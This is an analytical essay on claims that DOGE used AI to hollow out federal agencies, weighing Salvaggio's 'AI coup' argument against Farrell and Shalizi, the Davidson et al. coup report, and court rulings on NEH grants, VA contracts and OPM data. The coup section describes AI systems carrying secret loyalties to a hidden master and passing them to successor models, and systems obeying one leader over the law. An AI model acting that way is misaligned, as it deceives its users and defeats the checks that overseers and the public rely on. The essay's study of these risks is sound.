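In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell used his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, to summarise *AI as Social Technology*, a paper he wrote with the statistician Cosma Shalizi. They argue that speculation about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any mental task, helped to inspire DOGE. Someone who thinks that officials exist to carry out the leader's programme and that AGI is nearly here will easily conclude that machines should take over the officials' work.

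Salvaggio says the technical elite "must know" that its systems are unsuitable, while Farrell and Shalizi describe people who expected them to work. Shedd's enthusiasm on the leaked recording fits their account of motive better. So does the timing at GSA, which was cutting its software developers while it launched a chatbot that could do only a little of their work. A cynic might do that, but so would someone who thought much better software was only a year away.

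Farrell considers AGI speculation one of several causes, and he would be "startled" to learn that Vought had been reading the online manifestos in which much of it circulates. But he sees a debt to Nick Land, a philosopher of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" movement, in the way some of DOGE's admirers talk about remaking the state in the image of the machine. Salvaggio also blamed talk about powerful AI, but he blamed warnings that it might destroy humanity. The expectation that AI would soon be useful is a much more direct reason to dismiss staff.

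The most valuable part of Farrell's post is about reformers on the centre-right and the left who are easily mistaken for DOGE's allies because they have long wanted a faster, less wasteful government. DOGE wanted officials to respond mainly to the people at the top, whereas these reformers want to trust officials more and free them from layers of rules, so that they can deal with the public directly and adjust their goals as they learn what is going wrong. Farrell calls this "more or less the opposite of DOGE", though he admits that DOGE's plans for AI are less clear. He also notes that whatever helps Trump get round obstructive officials would help the Chinese Communist Party build officials who never obstruct.

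Salvaggio tells his readers to ask who controls the machine. Farrell asks whom the government should respond to, which is a harder question because American officials answer to all three branches of government and to the public. Congress writes the laws they carry out, the president directs them, courts correct them, and members of the public bring them problems that none of the branches foresaw.

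The question also exposes a weakness in the case for presidential control. A disability office has to pay people quickly, catch fraud and treat similar claims alike, and these goals conflict. No president has a view on how many honest claimants should wait an extra month so that the office can catch one cheat. Examiners now settle such trade-offs case by case, and an AI system that replaced them would have to do the same. Even if the system followed every presidential instruction, whoever set its defaults would be making policy, probably without noticing.

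AI has improved so much since early 2025 that expecting it to do a large share of an office's work no longer seems foolish. This strengthens the technical case made by DOGE's optimists, but it doesn't help settle whom the AI should serve.

### Coups with very capable AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) assume that AI will become extremely capable, an assumption Salvaggio rejects. They mean systems that outperform the best human experts at the skills needed to take power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. They wrote in April 2025 that AI would need abilities "far beyond those we see today" to notably raise the risk of a coup.

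They have in mind AI on a far larger scale than a chatbot for GSA staff. They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have chips capable of about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a top expert, all working day and night.

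Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make such AI dangerous:

- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders have to win and keep the support of human staff, but a developer could build obedience to one person or a small group into a machine.
- **Secret loyalty.** An AI system appears to serve everyone while working for a hidden master. If it also helps to build its successors, it can pass the loyalty on to them, and eventually to systems that an army buys.
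- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to outmanoeuvre everybody else.

Singular loyalty rests on an old idea, that dictators need other people's cooperation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, observed that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes himself or hold all the army's guns, so he depends on a great many people who might stop cooperating. Davidson added that industrial economies did better with educated, free populations, which helped democracy spread, and that AI could reverse this by making the population unnecessary.

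A president needs secrecy less than a company does. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Davidson explained that a company that hid a loyalty in its model would have to worry for years that someone might test an old copy and find it. A president could openly demand loyal systems and say that the law entitles him to them. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the unitary executive theory. Davidson replied that an army of robots obeying only the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution, but he was not confident that the text forbids it.

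One of the report's scenarios closely resembles Salvaggio's subject. A popular president announces that AI will be deployed throughout the executive branch. He demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal checks that they are legal. The press objects and officials resign, but he still replaces staff with loyal AI systems. The courts allow it under pressure from him.

Parts of this scenario had already happened when the report came out, including the resignations, the outcry and the president's haste, but AI systems loyal to the president had not appeared. GSA had said that its chatbot was not for official decisions, and no public order told federal AI systems to rank the president's instructions above the law. The scenario therefore usefully describes what a critic of DOGE should look for, but it is poor evidence about what DOGE had done.

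The report also covers democratic backsliding, which includes executive aggrandisement. It describes two ways AI in ordinary civilian agencies would contribute, one of which is by replacing human employees with loyal AI systems. An employee can delay an order, refuse it or tell the press, and replacing that employee removes this check. Davidson and colleagues are especially concerned about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions. They agree with Salvaggio almost completely on this point, although he expects the AI to do the job badly and they expect it to perform very well.

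The other way is extra capacity, which Salvaggio does not consider. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. A tax agency that can audit only a small fraction of returns has to choose its targets and may have to defend the choice. With cheap AI labour, it could audit every prominent critic of the president and find something wrong with many of them, without breaking any tax law. A state that can enforce every law against whomever it likes may be worse than the hollowed-out, non-working state that Salvaggio fears.

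Davidson discusses the United States in the AXRP interview but does not mention DOGE. He says that mature democracies have resisted military coups well, but have done less well against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power, as in Hungary and Venezuela. Many commentators, he says, think this is happening in the United States "to a very large extent". He also says that Musk was "totally shameless" in altering Grok's prompts to promote his political views.

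When asked, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he called "very made up". He reasoned roughly that two uncertain steps, each about 40 per cent likely, would both have to happen. That gives 16 per cent, and he then wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a president or a company might try. The estimate is mainly useful as a sign that someone who has studied the question closely does not think the danger is remote.

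Salvaggio and Davidson disagree most sharply about how capable AI has to be. Salvaggio thinks people only need to believe in AI long enough for civil servants to be removed. Davidson and colleagues think it must surpass human experts, at least for the takeovers that worry them most. But much of what they say about civilian agencies requires far less. A system that rejects benefit claims on command, or drafts enforcement letters to a list of opponents, only needs to be as competent as the clerk it replaces. Schneier and Sanders describe this intermediate level of capability, which AI reaches long before it can plan a coup. The civil service could therefore lose much of its power to refuse orders while the government's AI is still fairly ordinary.

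### Rules for loyal machines

Salvaggio tells opponents not to argue about the technical limits of particular systems. Davidson and colleagues want rules and a great deal of technical work to enforce them. They say AI companies should train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a model, and that outside auditors should look for hidden loyalties with access to the training data as well as the finished model. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which four teams tried to find a hidden objective that researchers had given a model. The three teams with access to the training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed.

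For governments, they recommend that official AI not serve partisan interests, that both Congress and the executive build the expertise to oversee it, and that armies buy from several suppliers. They put some faith in contracts, because a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. This would hinder a president who wants an obedient system, but less so if another supplier is willing to sell him one, and Elon Musk already owned an AI company when he began leading DOGE.

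The rule that AI should follow the law is hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal, as the report acknowledges. The freeze on USAID's funding was such a dispute. A payment system instructed to obey the law would have had to decide whether the president's freeze or Congress's appropriation counted as the law. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that the AI might predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its justices were acting in good faith. This might produce better answers than a frightened official would, but it would also give the company that trained the model a say in disputes between the branches of government, which is close to what Salvaggio feared.

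Davidson told AXRP that talking about coups helps researchers think clearly, but that in many settings the word sounds extreme and seems to accuse particular people, so he often prefers to talk about checks and balances or the rule of law. Salvaggio acknowledged that an "AI coup" may sound "conspiratorial or paranoid" but used the term anyway. The term drew attention to his essay, but it also committed him to a claim about what Musk and Trump intended, while his best arguments are about what their successors would be able to do.

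## What happened in federal agencies after the essay

The best-documented use of AI by DOGE was at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which gives public money to scholars, museums and archives. In early April 2025, DOGE staff cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million, from a list that one staff member had used ChatGPT to help draw up. Scholarly associations and grant holders sued, and they won in May 2026, as PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reported. Judge Colleen McMahon's opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it is much better evidence than the leaks and anonymous officials Salvaggio had to rely on.

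### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

Outside experts and staff review each proposal to the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH). By law, the chairperson then awards grants after hearing from a council of private citizens. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants, whose recipients had broken the terms.

In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end programmes on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities then rated the connection of each grant made since January 2021 to DEI and related subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. On 12 March two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as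 "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and had listed some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants".

Fox then turned to grants that the staff had rated not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description, asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with yes or no and explain the answer in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how plastics companies got cities to rewrite their building codes, a project to recover ancient Jewish writings from damaged manuscripts, and a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

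Judging by the totals, ChatGPT's answers seem to have made little difference to which grants were cancelled. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, testified that the aim was to "start afresh" with "a clean slate". On 1 April he asked DOGE to keep any grant whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so even a "no" from ChatGPT apparently did not protect a grant.

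McMahon lists ChatGPT's rationales, keyword searches and award dates among the means DOGE used to select grants. Comparing ChatGPT's answers with the final lists, grant by grant, would show how many projects lost their money because ChatGPT answered "yes".

The case fits Salvaggio's description of language models as "pretext generators", except that DOGE made little use of the pretext at the time. The termination letter that McMahon reproduces cites the president's agenda and the government's fiscal priorities, and mentions neither DEI nor AI. McDonald, whose name DOGE typed at the bottom of the letter, did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. Government lawyers later argued in court that Fox had used ChatGPT only to draw out how a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon rejected this attempt to shift responsibility to a machine, comparing it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil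 made me do it", in a passage quoted by SDNY Blog (2026). She wrote that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that using it excused nothing.

### Contracts and regulations

The evidence from the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is harder to interpret. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote a contract-screening tool there in March 2025, on his second day in the job, and ProPublica obtained the code. The tool gave an older OpenAI model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract. Lavingia instructed the model to mark as "munchable" anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care", according to ProPublica's analysis of the prompts. The model put the value of more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. It also labelled a core part of the VA's procurement system munchable.

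The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, or about 1.2 per cent. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 of its roughly 76,000 contracts, or 0.8 per cent. On these figures, a flagged contract was hardly more likely to be cancelled than any other. But two dozen is a minimum, and some of the 600 cancellations may have come before the tool existed. A reliable list of cancelled contracts would show whether flagged contracts were cancelled more often, but two senators called the list the VA gave Congress "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", ProPublica later reported.

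Lavingia said that no contract ended "without human review", and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The VA said its own experts reviewed the contracts in several rounds. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Even before Lavingia arrived, staff who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in 255 characters, sometimes within hours. Human review under those limits would not catch many mistakes, whether people or software had made them.

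DOGE aimed to use an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, according to Schneier on Security in September 2025. An agency that wants to repeal a rule normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court will accept. Software that drafts the proposal faster doesn't remove any of these steps. To show that the tool was making decisions, a critic would have to match its recommendations to rules that agencies repealed and show that officials had ignored the comments.

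### Staff and their knowledge

Salvaggio expected AI to push officials out by seeming able to replace them. Federal agencies did lose people. American Oversight, a watchdog group that has sued for DOGE's records, writes in *Everything We Know About DOGE (And Why We Don't Know More)* that DOGE eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs, and that it fired or placed on leave tens of thousands of employees in its first months. These are rough totals from a critic, and they don't separate jobs cut because AI could do the work from jobs cut for other reasons.

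In 2025, VA officials spoke of cutting about 80,000 of nearly 500,000 employees. In March of that year, DOGE officials proposed consolidating the benefits claims department by relying more on AI, according to documents obtained by ProPublica. The VA was considering layoffs and automation at the same time, but most of its employees work in hospitals and clinics, so a plan for processing claims cannot explain a cut of that size.

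There is better evidence that cuts led to automation than that automation led to cuts. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture. At a conference in October 2026, Rojas rejected the rule that a person should always review what an AI system does. "I think that's untenable", he said, because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back.

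Rojas said the agents should have minimal privileges, and that an agency should let them run alone only if it had analysed and continuously monitored its networks and had a good system for managing risk. He was talking about IT, where a mistake may be easier to reverse than a wrongly refused pension. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, argued at the same event for keeping people in the loop. Other agencies described much milder uses. A State Department official estimated that its chatbot saves people about two hours a week, which is useful but not enough to replace a workforce.

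In Salvaggio's account, the promise of AI leads to staff cuts. Rojas describes a department that lost its resources first and now needs the software as a result. This explanation is less conspiratorial and perhaps more worrying, because it doesn't require anyone to believe anything foolish about AI. Agencies could show how common this is by publishing who or what now does the work of each post they abolished.

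DOGE bypassed experts at the National Endowment for the Humanities while they still worked there. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told one grant holder that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

### Who gained control

In an email on 1 April, McDonald conceded to Fox that "it's your decision". DOGE drafted the termination letters and sent them from an account outside the NEH. McMahon concluded that DOGE, not the agency's chairman, had ended the grants.

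It is less clear that the president gained control. The day before, Fox had written to McDonald that he and Cavanaugh were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that neither the White House nor its budget office had pressured them, and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. The two men were broadly following Trump's executive orders, but they chose the grants by their own admittedly "subjective" judgement. Those who defend DOGE as a way to make officials answer to an elected president need to explain why two young appointees could cancel $100 million in grants and invent pressure from above to do it.

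Salvaggio was more concerned about companies. In June 2025 he pointed to $113 million in federal contracts for Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by Peter Thiel, and to Palantir's agreement to add Musk's Grok model to its platform. He presented this as part of a surveillance system that would outlast Musk's time in government. The contracts show that Palantir was selling more to the government, but not how much power it gained. That power depends on who can change the system's instructions and whether the agency could move its data to another supplier. At the NEH and the VA, DOGE's own employees wrote the prompts, and they used general-purpose models.

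DOGE's clearest gain was access to data, though auditors have struggled to find out how much. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) spent 18 months examining DOGE's teams at six agencies. The teams had access to more than 23 systems at four of them, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026). The GAO could not establish what the teams could do in those systems because the agencies withheld details. The VA and the Small Business Administration did not answer its requests.

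On 20 October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had broken federal privacy law when it gave about twenty DOGE agents access to the records of tens of millions of past, current and aspiring federal workers. The government said DOGE needed the access to modernise the office's systems. Cote did not find this credible because earlier modernisation projects had not needed personal information (FedScoop, *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, 2026).

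Many of those agents have since left, and the office has withdrawn their access. Because they may already have copied data, the workers have asked Cote to order the deletion of anything extracted. She has not yet decided on a remedy. The ruling supports Salvaggio's March 2025 warnings about personal records, but the violation she found concerned who was given login access, which would have been just as illegal without AI.

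### Congress's money and the predicted crisis

Salvaggio wrote that the AI coup would be complete when an automated system took over Congress's control of spending. Officials have since withheld a great deal of money, but they did so themselves rather than through an automated system. In 2025 the administration froze thousands of grants funded by two Biden-era laws on climate and infrastructure. An appeals court ruled against that freeze in August 2026 but said that agencies can't be forced to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

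Courts have ruled both for and against the government in other disputes over how far officials may go in withholding money. The federal appeals court in Washington lifted a block on the White House budget office's pause on grants and loans, finding the case moot because the office had already withdrawn the memo that ordered the pause (Law360, *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*). In Massachusetts, a judge held that a standard termination clause does not let agencies cancel grants merely because their priorities have changed. The government asked for a pause on that decision while it appealed (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*).

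The NEH case comes closest to Salvaggio's prediction, because AI output went into a list used to stop money Congress had appropriated. But McMahon found that DOGE's officials had no authority from Congress over NEH grants and had replaced a statute with a presidential policy. Her objection would have applied even if Fox had made his list without AI.

DOGE also had much less effect on total spending than it claimed. Federal obligations for contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in 2025, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026). About $110 billion of the $215 billion that DOGE says it saved came from these three categories, but GAO could not verify the method behind 96 per cent of the reported savings on grants. DOGE also counted $1.7 billion in savings from a military health contract that nobody had terminated or reduced. The rise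 in obligations makes it hard to argue that DOGE, with or without AI, had taken over the federal budget, although Congress may not have got its way on every programme, since an agency can lose its funding while spending grows elsewhere.

The AI-driven national crisis that Salvaggio described has not happened either. He expected data to leak through badly written AI code, but giving people too much access was enough to put it at risk. The security failures that auditors have documented were conventional. At the Treasury, a DOGE employee sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval, and the bureau that runs the payment systems issued a laptop without making sure that its user had agreed to the security rules, according to MeriTalk. Government Executive (2026) noted that a whistleblower at the National Labor Relations Board had alleged that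 DOGE extracted large amounts of data there.

### Courts, auditors and voters

The courts restrained DOGE, but slowly. McMahon suspended the NEH terminations in 2025 and gave her final ruling thirteen months after DOGE sent the letters. By then the delay had harmed some people. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers, says her grant required her to take leave from teaching, and DOGE cancelled the rest of the money three months into her year.

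Without the lawsuit, the use of ChatGPT might never have become public. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and wrongly described them as the complete record. McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Other agencies may well have used chatbots in similar ways without being sued, so the known cases are weak evidence of how common the practice was.

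DOGE's legal status has made scrutiny harder. In one case the government argued that DOGE counted as an agency for lending staff to other departments, but declined to say that it counted as one under privacy and public records laws. The judge called it "an agency when it is convenient". In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about whether DOGE's records can stay secret. If DOGE counts only as part of the president's office, the public may have to wait until at least 2034 to see the records, according to American Oversight.

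The auditors had less success than the courts. GAO identified 206 people who had worked for DOGE at the White House level, at least 128 of whom had left by the end of January 2026. The president's office did not respond to GAO's requests for the 206 people's training records and financial disclosures, so GAO could not tell how many had completed the required ethics training.

Salvaggio described Musk's departure in May 2025 as a success for the people who had organised against him, and noted a sharp fall in Tesla's sales. The protests may have mattered, but Musk left on the day his 130-day appointment ran out. DOGE's closure is also weak evidence that they worked, because Trump had set the date in his original order. Cote ruled that the closure "narrows, but does not eliminate" the chance of the same conduct happening again.

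The elections of November 2026 may do more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Democrats had asked for the GAO's audit while in the minority, and one of the agencies, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, refused to cooperate partly because the request came from a committee's senior minority member and not its chair. Democrats will chair the committees from January, so agencies will no longer have that excuse. Salvaggio's scenario assumed "a do-nothing Congress". Voters have since replaced the Congress he was writing about, but it is too early to say whether the new one will use its position.

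### What better AI changes

In February 2025 Salvaggio wrote that "automated systems cannot ensure secure code", and gave this as the reason to expect a data breach. That is no longer true as a general statement. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Ordinary testing tries a program on a limited number of inputs, while a formal proof shows that a stated property, such as never crashing with a memory error, holds for every input the statement covers, and a computer checks each step. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

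Each of these proofs covers only the property that someone chose to state, sometimes only for inputs up to a certain size, and an agency in a hurry can still deploy unverified code. But an administration that wanted secure automated systems could now get much closer to them than Salvaggio thought possible. This weakens his prediction of a crisis, and with it his idea that the technology companies would profit from being the only ones able to repair the damage.

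Better models would also have avoided many of the VA tool's mistakes. Lavingia used outdated models and gave them only the opening pages of each contract, so a current model given the whole contract should rarely mistake $35,000 for $34 million. It still could not settle which services the VA should buy and which it should provide itself, because officials and Congress disagree about that.

Most of the harm described in the court rulings would have happened even with good software. If ChatGPT had applied a careful definition of DEI perfectly to every grant, DOGE would still have been punishing projects for their viewpoint, which McMahon held unconstitutional. No proof about a computer program would have stopped the Office of Personnel Management from giving DOGE access to its records.

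More capable AI also makes it more tempting to do without human reviewers, as Rojas proposes, and brings closer the danger Davidson and colleagues describe, that leaders will replace staff with AI systems that obey them. In the NEH case, McDonald was a reluctant official who failed to save the grants he wanted to keep, but his email objecting to the cancellations and admitting that the decision was DOGE's became some of the strongest evidence against the government. An obedient AI system in his place might have left logs for a court to read, but they would probably not have included an objection.
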